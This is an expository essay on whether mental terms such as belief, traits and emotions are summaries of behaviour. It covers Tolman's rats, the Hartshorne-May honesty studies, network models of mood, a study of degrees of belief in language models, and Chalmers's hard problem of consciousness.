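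One meal could hardly have taught these rats a route through fourteen junctions, since the rats with daily food had taken many days to learn it. They must have learned much of it while wandering the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it was a serious problem for the common theory that animals learn only when a reward strengthens what they have just done. Defenders of that theory pointed out that even the rats without food improved slightly, and suggested that being taken out of the maze was itself a small reward. That might explain the slight improvement, but it does not so easily explain the sudden improvement after the meal.

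Latent learning is also evidence against a summary that covers only what an animal has done so far. Until one group of rats first found food on the eleventh day, they had behaved much like the rats that never found any. A summary of their errors up to then would not have shown that they knew the maze. Rachlin could reply that the relevant pattern covers a longer time, including the twelfth day, when these rats ran almost straight to the food. This reply does not account for the rats that never found food, which had presumably learned as much from the same ten days in the maze but never showed it in their actual behaviour.

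The experiment is compatible with treating knowledge as a disposition to behave. All the rats that had explored the maze were disposed to take the short way once they had found food at the end of it, and Tolman and Honzik put food there for only one group. We can say that the rats without food knew the way, as we can say that an unstruck glass is fragile, but this leaves open what it was about the rats that made it true. Tolman later proposed that they had something like a map of the maze in their brains.

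Skinner's argument also survives, perhaps surprisingly. Anyone who knows that a rat has explored a maze for ten days and then found food can predict that it will do well the next day. The prediction relies on the rat's history and requires no mental map. The experiment rules out predicting from the last few runs alone, but Skinner had always said that psychologists must take an animal's history into account. Tolman and Honzik changed the rats' circumstances and counted their errors, but they did not look for two kinds of behaviour that still went together when the circumstances were the same, as Sober's test requires.

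A map should be more useful when a rat faces a situation it has not met before. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout route, then blocked that route and opened a fan of new paths. The most commonly chosen path pointed roughly towards the food, although none of the rats had ever found food by taking it. Someone who knew only which paths had led to food before would not have predicted this. But a lamp shone near the food during training, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results.

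## Statistical studies of traits and beliefs as summaries of behaviour

When we call a child honest, we may mean that something in her stops her stealing, or only that she seldom steals. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May collected the first large body of evidence on this question by giving American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when nobody seemed to be checking. They published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928).

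*Virtue, character and situation* (Webber, 2006) describes a study by Hartshorne and May of more than 8,000 children aged between eight and sixteen. The children could cheat on a test, lie about having cheated, fake a record of their athletic performance or pocket a small sum of unattended money. Those who cheated in one exam were likely to cheat in the next, but their cheating was very little help in predicting who would take the money. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait and that a child's conduct depends on the situation.

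Psychologists measure this kind of consistency by a correlation, which is 1 if one score predicts another perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The usual figure for the average correlation between two different honesty tests is 0.23. If half the children cheat on each test, this means that about 62 in 100 of those who cheat on the first will cheat on the second, compared with 38 in 100 of those who don't. A teacher who used the first test to guess who would cheat on the second would be wrong 38 times in 100, compared with 50 times for a coin toss.

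### Why averages predict better than single acts

The picture changes if we add up each child's results on several tests. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the relevant formula in 1910. If any two tests have a correlation of r, the correlation between a child's total on k tests and her total on k further tests of the same sort is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To see why, put every test on a scale where its variance, a measure of how far scores spread out, is 1. There are k × k ways to pair a test from the first total with a test from the second, and each pair contributes r to what the totals share, which makes k²r. The variance of one total is k, or 1 for each test, plus r for each of the k(k − 1) ways to pair a test with a different one in the same total. Dividing k²r by k + k(k − 1)r gives the formula. For nine honesty tests, the result is:

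9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73

| Tests in the total | Correlation with an equally long new total | Correlation with a single new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Adding up test scores works because the peculiarities of each test, such as whether a child happened to know the answers, tend to cancel out, while whatever the tests have in common accumulates. But even an endless record of a child's past tests would correlate only 0.48, the square root of 0.23, with her result on the next one.

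J. Philippe Rushton and two colleagues pointed out in 1983 that Hartshorne and May's tests of helpfulness had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with one another. The total of five such tests had a correlation of 0.61 with a child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates, who had seen far more of the child's behaviour than any one test measured.

The philosopher John Doris thinks that the weak correlations are a serious problem for the idea of character. One of his arguments, as Romero (2025) presents it, is that effects in psychology are usually small or moderate, so we can't expect character to have a large influence on behaviour. By a common convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris added that we often care about one act and not the average. Learning that a babysitter is kind on the whole would not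 reassure parents who want to know whether he will harm their children next Tuesday.

But a weak correlation can still make a great difference to how often people commit rare acts. Suppose that people's behaviour follows a bell curve, that 23% of its variance comes from differences between people, and that a terrible act is one at least three standard deviations worse than the average act. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) Someone of average character would then do something terrible on about one occasion in 3,200. Someone whose character is two standard deviations worse than average would do so on one occasion in 100, and someone whose character is two standard deviations better, on about one in 300,000. Real behaviour may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, but the parents have good reason to care about a babysitter's record.

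The Spearman-Brown formula uses the correlations between tests without assuming anything about where they come from, so it cannot show whether honesty is a cause. It would work just as well if children from strict homes had learned to behave honestly in each test for a separate reason. Someone who thinks that "honest" is only an average can therefore accept that the average is useful.

### Traits as counts of acts

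In the early 1980s the American psychologists David Buss and Kenneth Craik turned the idea that a trait is a summary of behaviour into a research method. On their act-frequency view, to call Mary arrogant is to say that she has done more arrogant things than is normal over a certain period. This describes her conduct but does not explain it. The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire had defended a similar view against Ryle in 1953. He thought that a person must have done something generous to be generous, whereas sugar can be soluble without ever getting wet.

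To decide which acts count towards a trait such as dominance, Buss and Craik asked students to think of dominant people and list acts that showed their dominance. They then asked others how good an example each act was. They treated a trait as a category with clear and marginal members, just as a robin is a clearer example of a bird than a penguin is. *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions* (1981) describes studies in which people also reported how often they had performed such acts. Personality scores predicted the totals best for the most typically dominant acts.

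The act-frequency view has an advantage over simply looking for repeated behaviour, because it counts different acts towards the same trait. A dominant woman may interrupt everyone at Monday's meeting and rearrange her friends' holiday plans on Friday. Buss and Craik proposed measuring how many sorts of dominant act a person performs and in how many sorts of situation. This partly captures Ryle's point that vanity and intelligence show themselves in many different ways.

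In a 1989 critique, the psychologist Jack Block (not Ned Block, who imagined the conversation machine) objected, among other things, that Buss and Craik had relied on what people remembered about themselves instead of counting their acts. Someone who thinks of herself as dominant will probably say so on a questionnaire and also remember more occasions when she took charge. In 1998 Samuel Gosling, Craik and two colleagues checked such reports by filming group discussions and comparing what the participants said they had done with what observers counted on the tapes. Agreement varied greatly from one act to another, and on average people described themselves too favourably.

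A second problem, which better cameras would not solve, is that watching an act does not show how to classify it. If Ann refuses to give her brother a lift because she is late for work, the refusal should not count towards her anger. To leave it out, the person counting has to know why she refused. Geach found the same difficulty in defining a belief by behaviour.

Counts of behaviour can also miss a trait when a stronger inclination overrides it. Webber discusses the experiments in which Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Though the man screamed and then fell silent, about 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. If we counted only what they did, we would conclude that most of these people had no compassion. But they often showed severe strain, and only 20% went to the end when someone who seemed to be another volunteer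 took over from the experimenter. Webber concludes that they did feel compassion but were more strongly inclined to defer to an expert. On this account, a compassionate person is disposed to feel an inclination of a certain strength, and whether she acts on it depends on her other inclinations.

Webber's account explains both the strain and the effect of replacing the experimenter. It is good evidence against equating compassion with a count of compassionate acts. Ryle could accept it, since he thought that moods and motives dispose people to feel as well as to act.

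### States sampled many times a day

William Fleeson, an American psychologist, avoided relying on people's memories by asking them what they were doing at the time. Participants carried handheld computers for two or three weeks. Several times a day they rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well their current behaviour fitted descriptions related to five broad traits, such as extraversion. Fleeson called the level of a trait at a given moment a "state".

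In a study published in 2001, he found that the typical person's behaviour regularly covered almost the whole range from very introverted to very extraverted. Over two weeks, people's behaviour varied more around their own average than those averages varied from person to person. Yet the averages hardly changed from one part of the study to the next. How much someone varied was also characteristic of that person, as the difference between summer and winter is characteristic of a city.

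Whether traits or situations better explain behaviour therefore depends largely on the length of time considered. In an experiment from the 1970s that Webber also describes, theology students walking to another building came across a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told to hurry, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those who thought they were early. The religious and moral views they had reported beforehand made no significant difference. Fleeson argued in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that situations are the better guide to how someone behaves at a given moment, and traits to how they typically behave over a long period.

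Fleeson and his colleague Eranda Jayawickreme developed "whole trait theory", on which a trait is more than an average and has two parts. The first is the whole distribution of a person's states, which is a collective description. The second is the processes that produce those states, including the person's goals and ways of interpreting situations. This seems a sensible way to avoid arguing about the word "trait", but it leaves open whether one process or many produce a given distribution.

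It is also unclear how much averaging many reports adds to a single questionnaire. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* (2024) notes that psychologists still disagree about what averaged states capture, although the averages agree closely with ordinary questionnaires about the same traits. In 2018 Katherine Finnigan and Simine Vazire tested whether people's averaged reports could help predict how friends and family saw them, and found that in general the averages added nothing to what one overall self-description predicted. People may already roughly average their own behaviour when they describe themselves, or both kinds of report may be biased in the same flattering way.

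Other people seem to keep such averages too. *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience* (2019) reports a study in which volunteers thought about famous people while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers could partly reconstruct the activity pattern for each person by adding up the patterns for various mental states, giving more weight to states the person was thought to be in often. Traits such as warmth also explained some of how the volunteers saw these people. So when the neighbour calls Ann bad-tempered, he may well be summing up many occasions when she seemed angry. This is evidence about how he thinks of her and cannot show why she is angry so often.

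### Traits as climate

Revelle and Condon (2017), in *Climate:Weather::Traits:States*, proposed that traits are to states as climate is to weather. A trait is a long-term average of what someone does and feels, while states change from hour to hour. We think about the weather when deciding whether to take an umbrella, and about climate when deciding whether to visit Warsaw in January.

Revelle and Condon compared passing states to weather and lasting traits to climate in order to look for causes that operate on both time scales. The comparison can sound like the view that a trait is only a summary, because the word "climate" names no cause if climate is average weather. But temperature depends on the difference between the energy that arrives from the sun and the energy that the Earth sends back into space. This difference varies over a day because the Earth rotates and over a year because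 its axis is tilted, and carbon dioxide changes it over centuries. Revelle and Condon argued that personality psychologists should similarly look for causes common to states and traits, and suggested sensitivity to reward and punishment, together with people's plans and goals.

The comparison also explains why a mental state may not match the current situation. The hottest part of the day comes two to four hours after the strongest sunlight, because land and water take time to warm up. Ann's irritation at supper may likewise be left over from an insult at noon.

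Revelle (2026), in *Five decades of modeling the dynamics of personality*, went further and argued that averages are the wrong thing to study. In his view, describing a person by an average is like saying that Mozart's *Requiem* varies around D. He gave the example of two years of daily weather from 87 cities, almost 64,000 records. The overall average temperature was about 18 °C, which describes no city in particular. Even a chart of how often each temperature occurs in one city leaves out the order of the temperatures.

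Revelle's alternative is a pair of equations, here for someone in a conversation:

change in the tendency to talk = S × c − C × a

change in talking = E × t − I × a

In these equations c is the strength of the cue, t the tendency, or urge, to talk, and a the amount of talking. S measures how much a cue excites the person, C how quickly talking satisfies the urge, E how readily the urge turns into talk, and I how strongly talking is inhibited, for instance by someone else's speaking. Revelle simulated two introverts and two extraverts who took turns talking and differed in how stimulating they found it.

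The first equation has a consequence that bears on the meaning of trait words. In a long conversation the tendency to talk can't keep rising or falling for ever, so its gains and losses must balance. If the cue stays the same, the average amount of talking is therefore:

average a = S × c / C

When a cue has a strength of 1, someone with S = 6 and C = 2 will talk at an average level of 3, and so will someone with S = 3 and C = 1. But if both have to keep quiet for ten minutes, the first person's urge to talk will grow twice as fast. An observer who knew only their averages would not expect this difference. In this model, S and C help to cause the talking, and the average results from them.

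"Extraversion" could refer to either the average or S. The average is a summary term in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, but S could be a real feature of someone's nervous system, which would make it a hypothetical construct. The climate comparison therefore supports the collective view less than its wording suggests, because its proposers expect to find something behind the averages.

### One cause, a summary or a network

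Suppose Ann snaps at people, slams doors, sleeps badly and broods about her brother, and these things tend to happen in the same weeks. Psychologists have three main explanations for such a pattern, and the word "angry" has a different role in each.

The oldest explanation is that one state produces all the behaviours, as a virus produces both a fever and a rash. Statisticians call such a state a latent variable, an unmeasured quantity inferred from several measured ones it is supposed to link. Once we know its level, it screens off each behaviour from the others, as thirst would in Sober's example of the rats.

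Alternatively, "angry" may only add the behaviours up. Economists calculate a cost-of-living index from the prices of bread, rent and bus fares, but the index does not make bread expensive. Such an index can be useful even if its parts are only weakly related.

The third explanation is that the behaviours affect each other. Brooding keeps Ann awake, lack of sleep makes her snap, and the quarrels that follow give her more to brood about. The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues have developed network models of this kind, first for mental disorders and then for personality. One of their papers, subtitled "You can't like parties if you don't like people", presents a model in which liking people leads someone to enjoy parties, and parties lead to more friends. The two can therefore go together without an inner extraversion causing both. "Angry" is then a collective description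 of a system that can keep itself going, like a storm.

| | One common cause | A mere summary | A network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Ann's acts go together | One state produces them all | No single reason | Each makes some of the others likelier |
| Correlations | Have to fit a strict rule | Can have any pattern | Are usually strongest between acts that affect each other directly |
| If Ann takes a pill that only helps her sleep | Her other behaviour stays the same | Her other behaviour stays the same | She also snaps and broods less |
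| What would change everything at once | Changing the common state | Only changing each act separately | Changing an act that affects many others |

The psychologists Clore and Ortony (2013) take a position close to the third. They argue that an emotion emerges from thoughts, feelings and expressions and does not cause them. If Ann judges that her brother has wronged her, feels unpleasantly stirred up and raises her voice, her anger consists of those things occurring together. The parts need not cause one another, since they may all be responses to the same insult, a cause outside Ann.

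The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Solving the Emotion Paradox* (2006), reviewed evidence against the idea that each emotion is a single inner mechanism. If fear were such a mechanism, a racing heart, a frightened face, running away and feeling afraid should occur together, but studies found only weak correlations between such measures. Frightened animals and people may freeze, keep watch or flee. Summaries of many studies found no bodily pattern that reliably distinguished anger from fear or sadness, and no consistent brain activity for anger, sadness, disgust or happiness. Fear was associated with activity in the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, in about 60% of the studies, but surprised faces produce similar activity there.

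Barrett found much stronger links, between 0.76 and 0.90, when researchers measured only how pleasant or unpleasant a state was and how intense. Facial expressions and reported feelings of anger or sadness agreed less well, at 0.34 to 0.52. She proposed that people have a broad feeling that varies in pleasantness and intensity, and experience it as anger or fear by applying a concept to it. The evidence against a common cause for anger may therefore support a common cause for feeling bad.

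Weak correlations alone can't rule out a common cause. If a state correlates 0.5 with each of two behaviours and nothing else links them, the behaviours correlate only 0.25 with each other (0.5 × 0.5). As Barrett acknowledges, people may also hide their reactions, and laboratory films may be too mild to frighten anyone. Hartshorne and May's figure of 0.23 is likewise compatible with a general honesty that has a modest effect on each test.

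The pattern of correlations is more informative than their size. Suppose a single cause has correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with four behaviours. The correlation between any two behaviours is then the product of their numbers, such as 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the first and second. If we divide the four behaviours into two pairs and multiply the correlations within the pairs, we get the same answer however we pair them:

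first with second, third with fourth: 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096

first with third, second with fourth: 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096

first with fourth, second with third: 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096

Now suppose the behaviours have no common cause and each one affects only the next in a chain, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. Behaviours two steps apart then have a correlation of 0.25, and those three steps apart 0.125. The first product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other two are only about 0.06, so a researcher with enough data could reject a single cause. Spearman used this sort of reasoning to argue for general intelligence.

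A network in which everything affects everything else about equally can produce correlations that look like the effects of a single cause. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that if mental abilities help each other to grow, people who are good at one will tend to be good at the others, even if there is no general intelligence. A table of correlations from one occasion therefore can't always distinguish a network from a common cause. It helps to follow the same people over time, as Fleeson did, and see whether poor sleep regularly comes before bad temper. Even then, a single cause could affect sleep first and temper later.

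The best evidence would come from changing one part and leaving the rest alone. Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2017) came close in a trial with 3,755 British university students who slept badly. They offered about half an online treatment for insomnia, and those students slept better than the others and reported less paranoia, fewer hallucinations, and less depression and anxiety. If one underlying condition had produced all these problems and the treatment had acted only on sleep, the other problems should not have changed. The treatment included techniques for dealing with worry, so it may have acted on more than sleep, but the result fits a network better than it fits a single cause or a mere summary.

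Mental words need not all have the same explanation. The children Hartshorne and May studied behaved consistently within one type of situation but not across types, so cheating in exams may have a common cause, while "honest" may only summarise how much a child cheats, steals and lies.

### Degrees of belief in language models

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a single variable behind the answers of language models, the programs that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. They asked whether one number, interpreted as a degree of belief, would let an observer predict a model's future behaviour from its past behaviour.

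There were three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In the first, a model received a patient's details, such as age, weight and blood pressure history, and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to predict which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

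For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model for 16 separate outputs. Three were about probability: a number between 0 and 1, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was whether to act, for example by screening a patient or voting a player out. The remaining 12 came in four sets of three, and the decisions within each set should have the same answer. In one set, the model had to decide whether to screen the patient if the rule was to screen when the probability of disease was at least 20%, whether to screen if missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, and whether to take a bet that would win four points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three when the probability p is above 20%, because 4 × p is then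 greater than 1 − p.

They assumed that for each case there was one unknown degree of belief, z, and that the chance of a yes depended on z in this way:

logit(chance of yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The constants α and β can differ between questions, but β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Suppose α and β are such that a z of 0.10 gives an even chance of a yes. A z of 0.30 then makes a yes about 79% likely if β is 1, and practically certain if β is 5. The larger β is, the more closely the system's decisions follow a definite threshold instead of shifting gradually with its belief.

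Smolin and Wilder also assumed that the 16 outputs are independent of one another given z. They estimated the constants from some of the cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from only the model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They then inferred z from only the decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They measured success partly by how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs correctly and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much less accurate for the less capable models. Those models' decisions became more likely as z rose, but the relationship was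 weak and noisy, whereas the stronger models came closer to applying a fixed threshold. Allowing two inferred quantities instead of one, or a more flexible curve, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder then made the test harder. They predicted answers to one kind of question, such as the bets, from constants estimated on the other kinds, and answers in one of the three domains from the other two. The predictions remained accurate for the best models but became significantly worse for the weaker ones. For the best models, the single probability they stated also had over 90% of the predictive success of the full set of answers. Weaker models often answered differently when the same decision was worded differently, and in particular were more reluctant to accept it when it was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can usefully be described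 as having degrees of belief, although the probability they state may not match the threshold they act on.

Each output came from a separate run, so an answer about a bet could not influence an answer about screening. This rules out a network, one of the three explanations. Deciding between a common cause and a summary is harder because the patients differ. An older patient with diabetes might get a higher probability and a yes to screening because each question separately leads the model to respond to age and diabetes. Skinner would say that an observer could predict every answer from the patient's details without mentioning the belief. In principle that is true, but a separate rule from the details to each of 16 outputs would be far more complicated than one number for each case. The belief is therefore at least a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

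Another experiment came closer to Sober's test, which requires the circumstances to stay the same. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times before answering. The reasoning differed each time because these programs choose words partly at random. The researchers took several answers from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning the answer followed. Decisions were generally easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning.

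So something that the case did not fix linked one answer to another, as thirst might link drinking to bar-pressing. Here, though, it was partly observable, because the reasoning was text that the model read before it answered and that the experimenters could read too. A behaviour analyst could count that text as one more circumstance. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to ascribe a belief to a particular run of a model and not to the model in general.

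Smolin and Wilder assessed belief purely by how well it predicts behaviour, and they write that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that language models believe anything. Interpretationists could not easily do so, since on their view having a belief amounts to being predictable in this way. Smolin and Wilder also warn that whatever produces these patterns may work quite differently from human belief. They tested only single decisions about questions with two possible answers, whereas Ryle's skater shows what he believes about the ice in many different ways.

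## Whether a collective description leaves out experience

People with toothache know that it hurts without watching what they do, and would know it even if they kept perfectly still. This is awkward for any view on which pain is a pattern of behaviour, since we learn about other people's behaviour by observing it. Such a view seems to imply that an observer could be better placed than the sufferer to know whether the sufferer is in pain.

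Ryle thought that people learn about themselves in much the same ways as they learn about others, but with more evidence, because they are always in their own company. He doubted that anyone could look inward at an emotion such as fury, since nobody can study their own fury coolly while feeling it. Ann would have to look back on her anger afterwards, as her brother can. His account is plausible for motives and traits but not for toothache, and Ryle didn't apply it to sensations, which he said people have but do not observe.

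Wittgenstein suggested that children learn to say "it hurts" in place of crying. If so, the words are part of how people behave when in pain, and nobody has to explain how the child found out that it was in pain. But unlike a cry, "it hurt yesterday, though I didn't show it" can be true or false. And someone who says "if it hurts tomorrow, I'll see a dentist" may not be in pain.

Skinner conceded more. He held that a small part of the world lies inside each person's skin, where only that person can respond to it directly. A decayed tooth, for example, stimulates only its owner's nerves. Adults teach a child to say "it hurts" when they see a fall or a hand pressed to the jaw, and the child later says it in response to the inner stimulation alone. Skinner thought that words for such things would always be less exact than words like "red", because the teachers cannot check what is going on inside.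 His account explains how people can report a toothache without observing their own behaviour. But it makes "toothache" refer to a condition of the body that the person responds to, rather than to a pattern of behaviour.

People can know something about themselves without observing it even when it isn't private. They usually know that their legs are crossed without looking, although anyone can see them. In the same way, Ann might know at once that she would snap at anybody who jostled her, so the speed of self-knowledge is a weaker objection to the collective view than it seems. Knowledge of how a pain feels is harder to account for.

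In his textbook *Consciousness*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2005) describes a patient coming round from an anaesthetic at the dentist's. The patient's brain starts to process signals again, but the patient also sees a dazzling light, tastes metal and feels a moment of panic. Frankish contrasts this with Cog, a robot that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were building. Cog could follow moving objects with its cameras and use the images to guide its hands. Its engineers could fairly easily have made it cry out when damaged, but Frankish did not think it would have felt pain.

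People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, sincerely say that they see nothing in part of their field of view. Yet when asked to guess where an object in that part is, they are usually right. A collective description that included their reports would still distinguish them from people with normal sight, who describe what they see differently. But blindsight shows that people can respond usefully to light without any experience they can report.

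### Easy problems and a hard one

The philosopher David Chalmers has made the most influential argument that an account of what people do leaves out experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he began with what he called the easy problems, such as how people tell stimuli apart, report their own states and control what they do. He expected them to take a century or two to solve, but called them easy because researchers know what a solution would look like. Each concerns a function, something a person or brain does, which we can explain by finding a mechanism that performs it. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies these functions.

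Chalmers illustrated the difference with genes. Biologists explained the gene when they found that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepted this but complained that nobody had explained how DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word, because to be a gene is to do that job. Chalmers said the same of life. Once biologists have explained how organisms reproduce, adapt and metabolise, no question remains about why they are alive. But he thought someone could accept a complete explanation of how the brain distinguishes and reports colours and still ask, without any misunderstanding, why seeing red feels like anything.

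A storm is like a gene in this respect. Once a meteorologist has explained how a warm sea supplies a hurricane with damp air, why the air rises and how hard the wind pushes on buildings, it makes no sense to ask why the moving air is also a storm. Likewise, once someone has explained every movement of the water in a tsunami, nothing about the tsunami is left to explain.

The howl of the wind and the chill of the rain are what a storm is like for people caught in it. If a description of the storm seems to leave them out, that is part of the problem of explaining people's experience, not a problem for meteorology. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, makes the same point about light. Paul Churchland had suggested that someone in Goethe's time might have doubted that physics could ever explain luminescence. Chalmers replies that the only thing physics could have seemed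 to leave out was the experience of seeing light.

If Chalmers is right, the comparison with weather fits only part of Ann's anger, namely the shout, the slammed door and perhaps what she would do on the bus. Her face also feels hot and her chest tight, and a full account of what she does and would do seems not to explain why she feels anything.

This doesn't support the view that her anger is a state of her brain, however, because a description of her nerve cells is also a description of what things do. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that groups of brain cells firing in step, 35 to 75 times a second, combine separate pieces of information, such as the colour and shape of a cup. Chalmers accepted that this might explain how the brain combines information, but asked why experience should accompany the combining. An appeal to evolution meets the same difficulty. *Consciousness, Quantum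 Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) argues that the problem is why subjective experiences accompany information processing, not why people and animals evolved the ability to do it.

### The explanatory gap

The American philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the phrase "explanatory gap" in 1983. If heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, we can see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure, and nothing about heat remains puzzling. Philosophers often suppose, for the sake of argument, that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. This might explain why an injury makes people pull their hands away, but not why it hurts. Levine concluded that our understanding has a gap, but he did not conclude that pain is non-physical.

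Chalmers turned the gap into an argument against materialism, the view that everything is physical:

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

He added that what cannot be physically explained is not physical. Levine rejected this last step because people might be unable to understand something physical.

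Frank Jackson illustrated this gap in 1982 with Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. A real scientist, the Norwegian Knut Nordby, was in a similar position. He studied colour vision but had no colour receptors in his eyes. Likewise, a neighbour who had never been angry might have a complete record of Ann's conduct and still not know how she felt.

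David Lewis replied that Mary gains only abilities, such as the ability to recognise and imagine red. This fits well with Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. Other materialists say that she comes to know, in a new way, a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone who knows that Cicero was bald might learn that Tully was bald without realising that they were the same man.

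### Zombies

A zombie, in Chalmers's argument, is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience. Zombie Ann has the same brain activity as Ann, shouts the same words and slams the same door, but feels nothing. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Zombies are conceivable. We can describe one without contradicting ourselves, even after careful thought.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, though perhaps only in a universe with different laws of nature.
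3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Dennett denies that zombies are conceivable. He thinks that people who claim to imagine one have not imagined everything a brain does. He compares their claim to supposing that a man could lose his health while every part of his body still worked perfectly. Chalmers lists Ryle among those who would agree with Dennett here.

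Many other materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. We can conceive of water without H₂O, but it is not possible. Kripke had argued in the 1970s that pain is different. When we think we are imagining water without H₂O, we are really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water, and there could be such a liquid. But someone who imagines pain without a certain brain process cannot really be imagining something else that feels like pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

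Chalmers uses a story about creation to support the step from the possibility of zombies to the conclusion that consciousness is something beyond the physical. If God could have made a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness, then after making all the physical things in our world, he would have had more work to do to add consciousness.

A much weaker argument is enough to refute the view that pain is a pattern of behaviour. Someone might think that any exact physical copy of Ann would have to be conscious, but that a robot like Block's, which works from a list, could behave like her and feel nothing. Consciousness would then be entirely physical, but a collective description of behaviour would still leave it out.

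Zombies also raise a problem for those who think they are possible. Zombie Ann would complain that nobody knows how angry she feels, and a zombie Chalmers would write papers about the hard problem. If they could do all this without consciousness, then ours seems to play no part in what we say about it. Kim reached much the same conclusion about anger that is distinct from any brain state.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) avoids this problem by adopting idealism, the view that consciousness is basic and the brain is only how it appears from outside. Human zombies are then impossible because the appearance cannot exist without the consciousness. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, can also call them impossible, but for the opposite reason, that a working brain is enough to produce consciousness.

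*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) argues that feelings such as pleasure and pain are closely tied to behaviour. One person might experience as red what another experiences as green without either behaving differently. But if a person's pleasure and pain were swapped, they would soon make choices that killed them. This is very plausible, but it assumes that people avoid things because of how they feel. Someone who thinks philosophical zombies are possible could reply that the brain alone causes behaviour. A person whose feelings were reversed would then go on eating sugar despite hating it. That would be bizarre, which is a good reason to doubt that feelings have no effects.

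### What an explanation can be asked to do

In *The Why of Consciousness*, a reply to Chalmers, the committed materialist Hardcastle (1996) doubts that scientists have to make consciousness stop seeming strange. She imagines a "water-mysterian" who accepts that water is H₂O and that this explains how it behaves, but still asks why water is H₂O and not something else. A "life-mysterian" accepts all of biology but still wants an explanation of "the aliveness of life". Hardcastle thinks there is nothing useful to say to either of them, or to people who insist on the hard problem.

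On her account, scientists explain something by finding how it corresponds to what happens in a physical system. Damage to particular parts of the brain takes away the ability to see colours, shapes or motion, and drugs can dull pain or change someone's mood. She thinks enough findings like these, as part of a larger theory of the brain, would explain consciousness. Explanations are made for particular audiences, and someone who rejects scientists' rules for judging them will not find them satisfying.

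Hardcastle admits that this will convert few people. Her water-mysterian is easier to answer than Chalmers, because the facts about H₂O imply that rivers contain a clear liquid that boils at 100 °C, and nothing else about water needs explaining. Her stronger argument is that our sense of mystery depends on how much we know. Water seems ordinary partly because chemists have connected it with so much else, and nobody yet has a comparable theory of the brain.

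The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*, tries to show why people would still ask whether experience had been left out even after a successful explanation. People can pick out an experience by recognising it and thinking "this feeling", and that thought has no logical connection with any description of what the experience does. So however complete a theory of the brain they are given, they can always think that all of it might be true of somebody who lacked *this*. Carruthers accepts that zombies are conceivable in this sense, but denies that this shows a gap in the explanation.

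He points out that scientists often end up answering a different question from the one they started with. Astronomers who asked why the sun moves across the sky each day eventually explained why it only appears to. Scientists also don't have to explain a fact again under every description of it. If Ann holds up five fingers, the number of fingers is also the smallest prime above three, but this is not a further fact to explain. A theory of consciousness should therefore explain why people can recognise their experiences immediately, why these seem private and hard to describe, and why no theory seems to account for them. It does not also have to explain every thought of the form "this feeling".

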